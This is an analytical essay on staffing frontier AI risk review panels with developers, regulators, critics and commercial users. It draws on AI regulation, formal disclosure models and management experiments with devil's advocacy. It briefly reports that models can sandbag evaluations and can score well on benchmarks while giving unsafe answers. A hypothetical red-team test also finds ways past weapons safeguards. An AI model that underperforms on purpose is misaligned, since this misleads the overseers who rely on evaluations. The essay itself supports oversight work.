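# Composing AI risk assessment panels from parties with opposed interests

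## What a frontier AI risk review decides and who might sit on it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, whereas older AI systems each did one job. In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for these models gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

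A risk review is a structured judgement of how dangerous a frontier AI model is and whether its safeguards suffice for a given use or release. The developer's own staff usually do most of the work, sometimes with outsiders checking it. If a panel does the judging, it can consist of neutral experts, or it can be a mixed panel, whose members have opposed interests because they stand to gain or lose from different verdicts. A mixed panel might include the developer, a regulator, a critic of the industry and a business that uses the model. Whether a mixed panel helps depends first on what it has to decide.

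### What goes into a review and what comes out

Capability tests show whether a model can do something dangerous, such as give a novice real help with a biological weapon. In safeguard tests, people or programs try to get past the model's refusals, filters and monitoring, as an attacker would. Threat scenarios connect those results to real-world harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sketches a simple scenario in which a moderately resourced criminal group uses a model to harvest email addresses at small firms, generate malware and write convincing phishing messages. The model reduces the time and skill each step requires, so attacks become more frequent and succeed more often. An analyst who can quantify each of those changes can estimate the extra loss.

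Ziosi and colleagues apply the risk management cycle used in older industries to AI. The organisation sets criteria for acceptable risk, identifies what could go wrong, estimates severity and likelihood, and compares the estimate with the criteria. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. The process produces a risk level (a number, a label such as "moderate", or a cell in a grid of probability against impact), a recommendation on release, and usually some conditions. Besides a simple yes or no, the recommendation can be to release the model in stages, release it only to vetted customers, or keep it in-house.

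Rules now set part of what a review decides. Companies that sign the EU code, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, commit to specifying what risk they will accept, determining whether the model meets that standard, and then deciding whether to proceed. Following the code is one way to comply with four legal duties listed by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University: evaluating models, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the models secure. In California, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before each new release, send catastrophic risk assessments to the state's emergency office and report critical incidents. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the state's legal threshold for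 "catastrophic" as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes one company's process. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report that assesses each threat, gives an overall level of risk, and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the case relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already impose similar risks.

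In all three arrangements, the developer makes the release decision. An outside panel would therefore only advise unless a law gave it more power, and its influence would depend a good deal on whether other people believed it.

### Why the evidence rarely settles the verdict

A capability test measures what a model can do, which Ziosi and colleagues distinguish from the risk it poses. A model that can explain a dangerous procedure causes harm only if somebody who lacked that knowledge asks for it, gets past the safeguards and manages the physical work, and each of these conditions needs its own estimate.

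The tests can also overstate or understate how well a model performs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes an "evaluation gap" between performance in testing and behaviour in use. Models can find shortcuts in multiple-choice tests and score too well. They can also underperform when tested, which researchers call sandbagging. In one study the report cites, models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable versions.

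There is little or no historical data on rare and severe events, so reviewers rely on expert estimates. Someone must then decide how much risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues note that frontier AI risks include economic losses, physical harm, loss of trust and violations of rights, which share no common unit. More testing would not settle whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a model that passes on everything else, a question they say is still open.

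In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a company threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). The company also acknowledges in its scaling policy that one party's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. Who is on the panel could matter where assessments are subjective or where parties disagree about what good assessment is.

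### The four parties

Nobody has measured how each party errs when it judges frontier models, so the tendencies described here are inferences from what each party knows and stands to gain.

*Developers* know the most about a model, including what data went into it, what safety problems came up during training and how it did on internal tests. Much of this never leaves the company. They also have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. A lenient verdict brings them revenue, while a delay for extra testing can lose them customers to a less cautious rival. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that many harms fall on third parties, which weakens the incentive to prevent them. A developer is therefore most likely to err by passing a model that should have waited, perhaps just by accepting a clean test result without asking what the test missed. But developers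 also have reasons to favor caution, since a disaster would damage the company that caused it, and a strict standard that binds everyone may suit a developer that already meets it.

*Regulators* that receive risk assessments and incident reports from several developers can notice when the same failure occurs at more than one of them, which no single developer can easily do. According to the legislature's findings in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), one purpose of this reporting is to let the government monitor and respond to dangerous capabilities as they emerge. Governments may also hold intelligence about who is trying to build weapons. Regulators' incentives could make them too strict or too lenient. The public will blame them for a visible catastrophe and will seldom notice a useful product that came a year late, which favors strictness. But many governments consider AI development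 economically and strategically important, so their officials may feel more pressure to approve than to refuse. Some public bodies also lack technical staff and may simply adopt the developer's account.

*Critics* are a loose group of academic researchers, civil society organisations and people who speak for affected communities. They know ways of breaking safeguards and kinds of harm that a company had no reason to look for. Outside attack teams get less access than internal ones but can produce distinct insights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If the danger is real, a critic gains in reputation and sometimes funding, and usually has past public statements that look better as a result. A late product does a critic little harm. The likely error is a false alarm, especially treating a gap in the evidence as a sign of danger. Not every critic leans that way on every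 question. One who thinks talk of catastrophe distracts from discrimination or fraud may be lenient about a weapons test and strict about everything else.

*Commercial users* are firms that build products on a model or use it in their operations. They see what happens after release, and many harms appear only once a model is part of an application and in wide use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. A hospital or software company would see such failures early. These firms want early, low-priced access with few restrictions, but they also have to answer to customers when the model gets something wrong. They will probably be demanding about everyday reliability and lenient about rare catastrophes whose victims are mostly strangers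 to them.

So a panel with four seats may not represent four opposed interests. The developer and the commercial user mostly want the same decision on release, and a regulator whose government is eager for growth may side with them. An organiser who chooses members by job title alone could end up with a panel split three against one.

### Expertise, opinion and interest

People who recommend "diverse" panels often mean several things at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a common belief that risk analysis is more likely to find risks when it includes independent review, expertise from several sectors and perspectives from different disciplines and affected communities. These qualities can vary separately. A biologist and a security engineer at the same developer differ in expertise but share an interest. Two university biologists with no money at stake may differ only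 in opinion. A biologist at the developer and another at an insurer that would pay for any damage may have the same training and agree on the facts, but still want opposite verdicts.

The difference matters because each gap needs a different remedy. A panel that lacks expertise needs information. Members who hold different opinions can, at least in principle, persuade each other with evidence. But evidence does not remove a member's interest in a particular verdict. That member may come to agree about the facts and still want the same verdict, and may have chosen which facts to mention with that verdict in mind.

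Institutions that run expert panels have long treated interests and opinions differently. The US National Academies' *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003), a rulebook for committees that advise the American government on science, defines a conflict of interest as a financial or other interest that could significantly impair a member's objectivity or give someone an unfair competitive advantage. The interest, ordinarily financial, must be current and one that the committee's work could directly affect. The policy allows members to hold points of view, which come from intellectual conviction or close association with a group. It even favours appointing people whose leanings balance one another, though it excludes anyone unwilling to consider contrary evidence. US law also requires an advisory committee set up by Congress to be "fairly balanced" in its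 members' points of view, as quoted in the National Academies' *Science and Technology in the National Interest* (2005).

If the mixed frontier AI panel followed the 2003 rules, about half its members would have to leave. A developer's employee could supply information but could not judge the developer's model, because the policy bars people from committees whose central purpose is to review their own employer's work. A commercial user whose product depends on the model would probably have a conflict too. The regulator and the critic could stay. The policy allows an exception for a conflict that is unavoidable and public. It also suggests getting an industry perspective by appointing people who know the industry without asking them to represent it.

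The National Academies and their critics have disagreed about how long a financial tie counts as a conflict of interest. In 2003 the Academies counted only current interests, while CSPI, a consumer advocacy group that examined the Academies' panels, counted any financial tie to a relevant company or industry within the last five years. A researcher who left an AI company two years ago and kept no shares would have a conflict only under CSPI's test. The Academies adopted a new policy in September 2021, which POGO (2021), a government watchdog group, criticised as still too weak. The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), which covers only the boards that oversee the institution's own programmes, still separates financial conflicts from public positions. Members with a financial conflict must sit out the decision, while members who have taken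 a public position only have to tell their colleagues. The policy also warns that colleagues may defer too much to a member whose employer pays for the work, a danger that reviewers who depend on an AI developer for access would recognise.

Anthropic applies a similar rule to its external reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. But it also asks for reviewers with reputational and other incentives to be candid, which are a kind of stake.

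### What would count as better judgement

A panel can be better in at least five ways, and it may improve in one while getting worse in another. One is accuracy, which is agreement with a known right answer. Another is calibration, which means that across many forecasts, about one in ten of the events given a 10 percent chance happen. A panel that gives every model the same average figure can be well calibrated but of little use. A third way is whether the discussion brings hidden assumptions to light, which may happen even when the final verdict is wrong.

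Speed matters because capabilities improve from month to month. Anthropic asks external reviewers for public comments within 30 days of receiving a report. A panel that argued for six months might deliver an excellent opinion after customers had stopped using the model. The last measure is acceptance, which is how far members and outsiders endorse the decision and will act on it. The National Academies treated acceptance as separate from soundness because a competent report can still fail if people distrust the committee behind it. Acceptance can also mislead, since a compromise may please every member and still be mistaken.

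Most questions before a frontier AI panel have no known answer when the panel decides, and many never get one. Suppose one member puts the yearly chance of catastrophe from a release at 2 percent and another puts it at 0.1 percent. A year without catastrophe had a 98 percent chance on the first view and a 99.9 percent chance on the second, so it favours the second by a factor of only 1.02. It would take about 120 such years to favour it tenfold. If the panel blocks the release, it won't get even this weak evidence. Some narrower questions are answered later, such as whether outsiders will break a safeguard within a month of launch, and a panel could score predictions about those.

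Evidence on mixed panels therefore has to come from related settings. Formal models predict what informants with a stake will reveal, given assumptions about their motives. Laboratory experiments can test panels on questions with known answers, which frontier reviews lack. In some experiments, the researcher assigns people to oppose a plan, as in devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry. Others use members who sincerely disagree or who profit from different outcomes. The stakes in these experiments are far smaller than those of a model release. Structured exchanges between AI experts cover the right subject, but differences of opinion are easier to find there than opposed interests. Panels in medicine and environmental regulation have real money and harm at stake, but organisers chose the members for their own reasons, so the mix of members may explain little of a good or bad result. Existing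 AI panels and outside reviews are closest in subject but have no comparison group. No study has randomly assigned interested parties to reviews of real frontier models.

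## What formal models predict when informants have a stake

A panel can reach a verdict by combining its members' estimates, for example by averaging them, or by treating members as informants who bring evidence to a separate judge. In formal models, an informant with an opposed interest tends to help when the judge can check the evidence, both sides have the means to look for it, and the judge understands what each side wants. A frontier AI review meets these conditions only in part, mainly because the developer holds most of the evidence.

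### Averaging estimates

Suppose four panel members each estimate how many serious misuse incidents a model will cause in its first year, and the panel reports the mean. For any set of estimates,

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the members − variance of the estimates.

With n estimates xᵢ, mean m and true value t, the identity is (m − t)² = (1/n)Σ(xᵢ − t)² − (1/n)Σ(xᵢ − m)². It follows from writing each member's error as the distance from the mean plus the mean's error, then squaring and averaging. The cross term disappears because distances from the mean sum to zero. The identity is algebraic, so it holds whether or not the members are skilled or honest.

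Let the true number be 10. In the mixed panel below, the developer estimates 4, the commercial user 5, the regulator 9 and the critic 20.

| Panel | Estimates | Mean | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 4, 5, 9, 20 | 9.5 | 40.5 | 40.25 | 0.25 | 7 |
| Like-minded | 4, 5, 6, 5 | 5 | 25.5 | 0.5 | 25 | 5 |
| Mixed, critic exaggerates | 4, 5, 9, 60 | 19.5 | 640.5 | 550.25 | 90.25 | 7 |

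The like-minded members are better forecasters on average, but they all guess too low, so averaging their guesses doesn't correct the error. The mixed panel's errors fall on both sides of the truth and nearly cancel.

This only works if members report what they believe. A critic who believes the figure is 20, and wants the panel's mean to be 20, would have to report 62 to offset the other three estimates. Reporting 60 would bring the mean to 19.5. The variance rises greatly, but the average error rises more, and the panel ends up further from the truth than the like-minded panel. The developer can do little to counter this because an incident count cannot go below zero, and cutting its estimate from 4 to 0 would lower the mean by only 1.

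The median is 7 whether the critic says 20 or 60, so it protects the panel against one exaggerator. But it is less accurate than the mean when everyone is honest, since 7 is further from 10 than 9.5 is. It also doesn't protect against a majority that leans the same way, such as three of four members who want the model released. A panel whose members care about the final figure should therefore be wary of simple averages, unless it can score the members' forecasts later and penalize exaggeration.

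### Evidence that a party can hide but not fake

Much of what a review needs is evidence rather than opinion. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examined the common belief that rivalry between interested parties brings out all the evidence. In their model, a party can withhold evidence, but any evidence it presents is verifiable.

One party may be enough to inform a sceptical judge. Suppose a developer has run a safeguard test with a result graded from A to D, and it wants approval. If the judge treats silence as an average result, a developer with an A or a B will show it. Silence then implies a C or a D, so a developer with a C does better by showing it too. Only a D stays hidden, and the judge can infer it. Economists call this unravelling, and it requires the judge to know that the test took place and which result the developer would want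 to hide.

In the model, as *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) describes it, a less sophisticated judge learns only what somebody presents. A rival can help, because when two parties want opposite verdicts, a fact that hurts one usually helps the other, who will bring it up. Milgrom and Roberts found that sufficiently opposed interests can reduce the judge's need for prior knowledge and strategic skill. But rivalry alone does not generally protect a naive judge. For example, a developer and a commercial user who both want an early release would be happy to leave out the same bad result.

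The rival also needs to have the evidence. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, point out that most earlier models, including Milgrom and Roberts's, give every informed party the same information. In a frontier AI review, the critic can present published research and its own attacks on the model, but not an internal test it has never seen. For that kind of evidence, the panel must again infer what it can from the developer's silence.

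Those inferences are often weak. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a line of models in which unravelling fails because the judge does not know how much evidence a party has, and the party cannot prove that it has none. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that a developer ran a particular test, a quarter of such tests go badly, and developers reveal only good results. Then 40 percent of developers are silent because they never ran the test, and 15 percent because they are hiding a bad result, so the chance that a silent developer is hiding something is 15/55, or about 27 percent. That chance rises to 69 percent if the panel knows that 90 percent of developers run the test, and to 100 percent if it knows that all of them do. A rule requiring developers to list every test they had run would therefore make their silence about a result far more informative, even if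 they did not have to publish the results.

According to *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022), a party may be able to withhold evidence from a judge who chooses among only a few actions, even when all of the evidence is verifiable. If a panel can only approve or reject, for example, a developer can report that its score fell within some broad range, and the panel will approve if results in that range are good enough on average. A developer with an excellent score loses nothing by reporting the same range, since it would be approved either way, so the panel cannot infer from a vague report that the score was weak.

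Kartik and colleagues add the costs of showing and hiding evidence. Disclosure can mean paying lawyers to redact documents, or revealing a trade secret to competitors. Concealment can mean a penalty, such as the $70 million that the US road safety regulator fined Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of deaths and injuries. In their model each party may or may not have evidence, the parties' evidence differs, and the effect of a second party depends on which cost is larger:

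- If hiding costs more, adding a second party makes the first disclose more. A company that hides a bad result hopes the judge will think better of its model than the facts justify. The other party's evidence will, on average, pull the judge back towards the facts, so hiding gains the company less. The judge always benefits.
- If showing costs more, the same pull works against disclosure. A company with a fairly good result may keep quiet to save the expense, although silence makes it look worse than it is. When another party's evidence is likely to correct that impression for free, the company has even less reason to pay. The judge can end up worse off than with a single informant, even if the two want opposite verdicts.

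If neither cost applies, a second party leaves the first one's behaviour unchanged and the judge simply gains the extra evidence.

Disclosure and concealment can both hurt a frontier developer. Its test results may contain commercial secrets or details that would help an attacker, while laws such as California's penalize failure to report. In the model, making disclosure less harmful to the developer, perhaps by letting companies submit evidence in confidence, does not reliably help once there are two informants, because each may rely more on the other. Raising the penalty for concealment is the safer choice where concealment already hurts the developer more than disclosure does.

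### Claims that nobody can check

A panel has no way to verify some of what it hears, such as an engineer's report that a model seemed evasive or a security specialist's estimate that the chance of a serious attack is 3 percent. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a decision-maker who consults two experts in turn, each of whom wants to pull the decision in some direction.

A single biased expert can reveal little. Take a risk score from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely in advance, and a critic who knows the true score but wants the panel to settle 10 points above it. If the panel believed the critic's number, the critic would add 10, and if the panel subtracted 10 to correct for this, the critic would add 20. The critic can credibly say only whether the score is "low", meaning below 30, or "high", and the panel then settles on the middle of that range, 15 or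 65. At a true score of 30, the critic would like the panel to choose 40, which is 25 points from either answer, so the critic has no reason to misreport on either side of the cutoff. With a bias this large, the panel could not believe a more detailed report. The example follows a 1982 model by Crawford and Sobel. As Beniers and colleagues note, Crawford and Sobel showed that communication improves as the two sides' preferences get closer.

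Krishna and Morgan found that consulting a second expert biased in the same direction as the first never helps. If both want a higher score, the second has little reason to correct an overstatement that suits them both. A panel that hears a developer and then one of its business customers may have this problem.

In the model, adding a second expert with the opposite bias always helps, because someone who wants a lower score will object when the first expert goes too high. One round of advice still does not reveal everything the experts know, but a longer debate in which they can rebut each other can. This is a reason for a panel to let parties answer each other instead of just collecting a written statement from each.

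But this model assumes that both experts know the truth. A critic without the developer's data can object only in general terms, and the panel will have trouble telling an informed objection from a routine one. The model also places the decision on a single scale, whereas a release decision involves several kinds of harm and several possible conditions. Reviewing this research in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, Sanesi and Vaccari (2026) note that the gain from a second expert depends on preferences, the number of dimensions, and the order of speaking.

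Sanesi and Vaccari study a source that can misreport but faces a larger penalty for a bigger lie, through lost reputation or legal trouble. This setting falls between Krishna and Morgan's, where experts can lie without penalty, and Milgrom and Roberts's, where parties cannot lie. It is probably the closest of the three to a frontier AI review. In their numerical example, put in terms of AI, a judge should approve a model only if its safety margin is above zero. Margins follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A source that favours approval reports a margin of 0.1 whenever the truth lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The judge cannot tell these cases apart and approves them all, which is a mistake in about 4 percent of all reviews.

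The judge can remove those mistakes in two ways. One is to require a higher reported margin. With the same numbers, a judge who rejected any reported margin below about 0.21 would never approve an unsafe model, because a source with a negative margin would lose more from so large a lie than it gained from approval. Sanesi and Vaccari accordingly find that a sufficiently sceptical judge can do better with one source than with two, since the second source adds its own distortions. The other way is to add an opposed source that faces a high penalty for lying. As that penalty rises, the added source's distortions fade, but its presence still restrains the first source.

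On this account, a critic's value to a panel depends heavily on what the critic loses by being wrong. A research group that publishes its methods and needs to be believed next year has a lot to lose, more than a campaigner whose supporters will forgive a false alarm. Making the campaigner more hostile to the developer would not make up for the difference.

Verdicts that are better for the judge can also leave the judge and the sources worse off in total. In the same example, one-sided advice leaves the judge and the two sources about 0.2 percent better off combined than accurate verdicts would, because the source that wants approval gains more than the others lose. That total would be a poor guide for frontier AI, where many of the people at risk are neither on the panel nor selling the model. Still, it shows why a developer could sincerely object that a more accurate panel had made things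 worse.

### Who does the searching

In these models the informants already have their evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, considered who will gather it. Beniers and colleagues give a simple version of the argument that applies readily to a release decision.

Suppose the default is release with standard conditions. One possible discovery would justify a wider release, and another would justify blocking the model. If both turn up, they cancel out and the default stands, as it would if neither did. The organiser can see the evidence but cannot write an enforceable contract that pays for it, so pay has to depend on the decision.

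Suppose each discovery is available half the time, and a search that takes one unit of effort finds it 80 percent of the time when it is available. Each search then succeeds with probability 0.4. A single investigator paid for any change to the default has a 40 percent chance of payment after one search but only 48 percent after two, because a second success would undo the first. To make those 8 extra points worth one unit of effort, the payment must be 12.5 units, so the expected payment is 6 units for 2 units of work. If each search succeeded half the time or more, no payment tied to the decision would motivate the investigator to do both searches.

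Using two advocates avoids the problem. Each advocate gets paid only if the decision goes their way, which happens when their own search succeeds and the other's fails. The probability of this is 0.4 × 0.6, or 24 percent, so a payment of about 4.2 units is enough. The expected total payment is 2 units, a third of what the single investigator costs.

The comparison assumes that the investigator works only for money. An academic who wants to know the answer, or whose reputation depends on not missing something, might do both searches for a flat fee. The case for partisans is therefore stronger for long, tedious searches than for interesting ones. For example, a determined opponent may be more likely than a neutral reviewer to finish trying thousands of variations on an attack.

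Advocates may also suppress what they find. Beniers and colleagues assume they don't, but a developer's team looking for evidence of safety may well find evidence of danger. If the team withholds it, the panel will learn of it only if the critic finds it independently. With equal resources the critic succeeds 80 percent of the time, so the panel misses one such discovery in five. A single investigator whose pay depends on the decision has the same temptation, since after finding both pieces of evidence it could hide one to get paid. A neutral investigator on a flat fee has no reason to hide anything, but may not look very hard.

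In a frontier AI review, outside teams usually have less access than internal ones, so suppose the critic finds a real danger only 20 percent of the time. Among cases where both a real danger and a sound argument for wider release exist, and the default is the right decision, the panel hears only the argument for release 16 percent of the time with equal resources and 64 percent of the time with the weaker critic. The verdict now leans heavily towards the developer, even though the panel has one advocate on each side.

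A judge who knows about the imbalance can correct for part of it. If a well-equipped critic searches and finds nothing, the chance that the danger is real falls from 50 percent to about 17 percent. If a poorly equipped critic finds nothing, it falls only to 44 percent, too small a drop to be reassuring. A panel that reports "the critic found no serious problem" should also state what access the critic had and how long it searched.

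The two sides' rewards differ as well. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, the organiser sets each advocate's pay so that searching is worthwhile. Nobody does this for a frontier review, where approval may bring the developer a lot of revenue and a block may bring the critic some attention. Paying critics for their time and giving them access would close part of the gap, though a critic paid by the developer would acquire a different interest.

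Beniers and colleagues add that the order of work also affects incentives. When both sides search at once over a long period, an early discovery by one can discourage the other, which can now hope only to restore the default. To keep it searching, the organiser has to pay for the default outcome as well, which sometimes rewards an advocate who did nothing. Letting one side finish before the other starts reduces this waste. Many European governments prepare budgets this way, with spending ministries making their case first and the finance ministry then looking for cuts. An AI panel could take the developer's report first and then pay the critic according to what the report contained. The drawback is a slower decision or less searching, which would be a problem for a panel with 30 days to comment.

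### Who judges

In all of these models, the judge is separate from the parties. In frontier AI reviews, the developer makes the release decision, so the party with the most to hide is also the judge. Unravelling cannot work there, because a company will not penalise itself for withholding information. A mixed panel could still inform others who can act on what they learn, such as regulators, customers and insurers. They would then be the judges in the models' sense.

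Letting interested members vote on the verdict creates a related problem, because they can act on their interests directly without having to persuade anyone. Three votes for release beat one against, regardless of the evidence. The models fit better with a panel in which the developer, the critic and the commercial user present evidence and answer each other, while people without a stake decide. This is close to the National Academies' rule for employees of a company under review.

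Besides knowing biology or computer security, those neutral members would need to know which tests a developer would normally have run, what each party gains from each verdict, and how much a party would lose if caught misleading the panel. A regulator that receives reports from several companies is well placed to learn which tests are normal. If it knows that nine in ten developers run a certain test, and one developer's report omits the result, it has good grounds to suspect that the result was bad. A panel of outside academics seeing its first company report might not notice the omission.

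## Experiments in which opposition is assigned: dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy

The advocates in the formal models argue because they gain from a favourable verdict. An organiser can also assign someone to argue the opposing side. Since 1969, management researchers have tested two ways to do this, dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy. The participants were mostly students and managers who had nothing to gain from one answer over another, so the experiments come close to isolating how argument alone affects a group. Groups using either procedure generally made decisions that judges rated above those of groups that talked freely, but in several studies their members were less willing to accept the result.

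### Where the procedures came from

Mason proposed dialectical inquiry in *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* (1969) as a planning method that would expose the assumptions behind a plan and suggest better ones. Mason tried it at a company called RMK Abrasives. Simko's doctoral dissertation, *An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies* (1992), reviews the early research and describes two camps of top executives there with almost completely contrary views about how to run the company. The executives had to decide before anyone could test which camp was right.

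Mason showed that every item of the company's ordinary operating data, such as profit and return on investment, could support either camp's plan. The executives were arguing about assumptions, though they had believed they were arguing about the data. Mason presented both cases to them, with the assumptions behind each, and asked them to write a new plan.

Mitroff and Emshoff (1979), in *On Strategic Assumption-Making*, recommended this kind of debate for ill-structured problems, where people disagree even about what the problem is. Release decisions are often ill-structured, since reviewers can disagree about both what a test result means and how much risk is tolerable. As Simko describes the method, planners identify the assumptions each existing plan depends on. They negate those assumptions and check whether the same data could support a plan built on the opposites. They then pool both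 sets, rate each assumption for importance and certainty, and build a final plan on the ones they can accept.

Mitroff thought the debate needed interested parties rather than "naive subjects". Most later experimenters dropped that condition. From the late 1970s, Cosier and others tested devil's advocacy as a rival method, giving opposing arguments to people who had never held either view.

### Both procedures on one claim

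Suppose a group of four has to judge the claim that a model's safeguards are adequate for public release. The main evidence is an attack test in which outsiders spent 500 hours trying to get the model to help with a weapon. They found two ways past the safeguards, and the developer has since blocked both.

In dialectical inquiry, the group would work like this:

1. Two members recommend public release and write down what has to be true for that to be sensible. Real attackers will be no more persistent than the testers, monitoring will catch those who try, and fixed weaknesses will stay fixed.
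2. The other two reverse each assumption and build a plan on the result. If attackers are more persistent, spread their attempts over many accounts and adapt old methods to get round the fixes, the developer should release the model only to vetted customers.
3. The pairs debate the assumptions using the same data. To the first pair, two weaknesses in 500 hours is a good result. The second pair points out that this is one per 250 hours, so a thousand people spending ten hours each might succeed 40 times, even if many of them found the same weakness.
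4. The whole group decides which assumptions to keep and writes a new plan. If it trusts the monitoring of business accounts but not of anonymous ones, it might recommend release to businesses first and a second attack test before anyone else gets access.

Devil's advocacy starts with the same recommendation and list of assumptions. The other two members then attack the recommendation without offering one of their own. They might say that the testers worked only in English, that nobody retried the two weaknesses after the fixes, and that the monitoring figures come from a simulation. The first pair revises the recommendation to address these objections, and the exchange repeats until both pairs can accept it or time runs out.

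Devil's advocacy will probably produce a stronger version of the original plan. The group may never consider restricting release to vetted customers, because nobody had the job of proposing it. Dialectical inquiry guarantees an alternative, but it can make the decision look like a choice between two plans when a third plan is best.

### Compared with free discussion

A panel of neutral experts who talk until they agree uses what researchers call the consensus approach. *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986) compared this approach with dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy. Groups of MBA students analysed a business case, and judges who taught and researched management rated their recommendations and the assumptions behind them. The dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy groups both scored higher than the consensus groups on recommendations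 and assumptions. The dialectical inquiry groups also scored higher than the devil's advocacy groups on assumptions.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, found the same gain over consensus among middle managers who were rising quickly in their companies and already worked on strategic planning. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy did equally well this time, and managers in both groups reported rethinking their own assumptions more than those in the consensus groups did. The managers used their method more than once, and with experience they made better decisions in less time. That favours a standing panel over a new one for each model, although the consensus groups improved with practice too.

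A group could get a good score by adopting its best member's answer. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, checked for this by comparing each group's work with its members' individual work. Groups using either conflict procedure made better recommendations than even their best member. Consensus groups did not significantly outperform their average member. If that holds for AI reviews, four specialists who simply talk until they agree may produce little that one of them could not have written alone.

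All of these scores depend on what management academics thought of a written plan. A group that has just spent an hour defending its assumptions will probably write them up well, whether or not the plan would have worked. A frontier AI panel would have the same problem if outsiders graded it on the quality of its report.

Some researchers used business games instead, in which a computer works out the consequences of each decision. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, had 16 groups of students and eight groups of managers run simulated companies. The dialectical groups spent more on factories and research than groups using devil's advocacy, consensus or no set method. They took this as a sign of long-term thinking, but a company can also invest too much. Each condition had only four student groups and two manager groups.

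Simko's dissertation gives somewhat better evidence. It used a business game with undergraduates, MBA students and managers, and tracked results such as return on investment. Dialectical inquiry outperformed consensus, so its advantage does not depend entirely on judges' preferences.

It remains unclear which procedure better exposes assumptions. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994), in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complicated planning task and found the reverse of the 1986 result. Devil's advocacy groups produced better assumptions than dialectical groups, though they took longer. Devil's advocacy groups whose members scored low on a measure of how complex their thinking was made worse recommendations than the other groups, and a few members did more of the talking.

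### Compared with a single expert's recommendation

A regulator who reads only the developer's own risk report is in what these researchers call the expert approach, where decision-makers receive one recommendation and no criticism of it. It is easier to improve on this than on a good discussion, because the readers may not have questioned the recommendation at all.

In an early experiment that Simko describes, Cosier and colleagues (1978) had 108 undergraduates manage a simulated shop with two products. Some received only an expert's plan, some a plan with a critique, and some a plan with a counterplan. A control group got no advice. The students with the critique earned more than those with the expert's plan alone or the two rival plans in all three of the game's markets, and more than the control group in two. In this version of dialectical inquiry, the students received both plans but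 didn't debate them.

Cosier and Aplin (1980) found dialectical inquiry weaker among professionals. They mailed a case and a committee report to planners at United Way of America, a charity network, and asked each to write a plan. Judges gave consistently low ratings to the plans from people who had received a plan and a counterplan, and thought those plans too cautious. Simko objects that the planners worked alone and so missed the debate that is supposed to make the method work. The objection is fair, but many reviews also work this way. An official who reads separate written statements from a developer and a critic is in much the same position as those planners, and may settle on something cautious that neither side has defended.

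Schwenk's 1984 experiment, *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, suggests why a critique might help more than a counterplan. Participants received an expert's report, some with a critique and some with a counterplan. The critique reduced the report's influence on their final recommendations, but the counterplan did not. Cosier and Schwenk had earlier suggested that two rival plans lead people to pick one, whereas a critique leads them to re-examine the evidence. A regulator worried about relying too heavily on a developer's report might therefore gain more from a detailed critique of it than from a competing report.

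Devil's advocacy also did better when groups met and talked. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995) compared the three approaches in groups that worked face to face or through computers. Devil's advocacy groups considered more solutions and chose a better one than dialectical or expert-approach groups, even though a devil's advocate offers no alternative. Perhaps a group looks for other plans when it sees its first one fail, but sees less need to when it already has two. Groups that worked through computers also considered more options than face-to-face groups, but needed more rounds of voting to agree.

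Schwenk pooled the earlier experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*. Devil's advocacy did better than the expert approach, but on ill-structured tasks Schwenk could not show that dialectical inquiry did. Neither procedure clearly beat the other. All of this could be true if dialectical inquiry helps a little less than devil's advocacy, or if its effects vary too much between studies to give a clear average. The results don't contradict the gains over consensus that Schweiger and colleagues found, because Schwenk's baseline was the expert approach.

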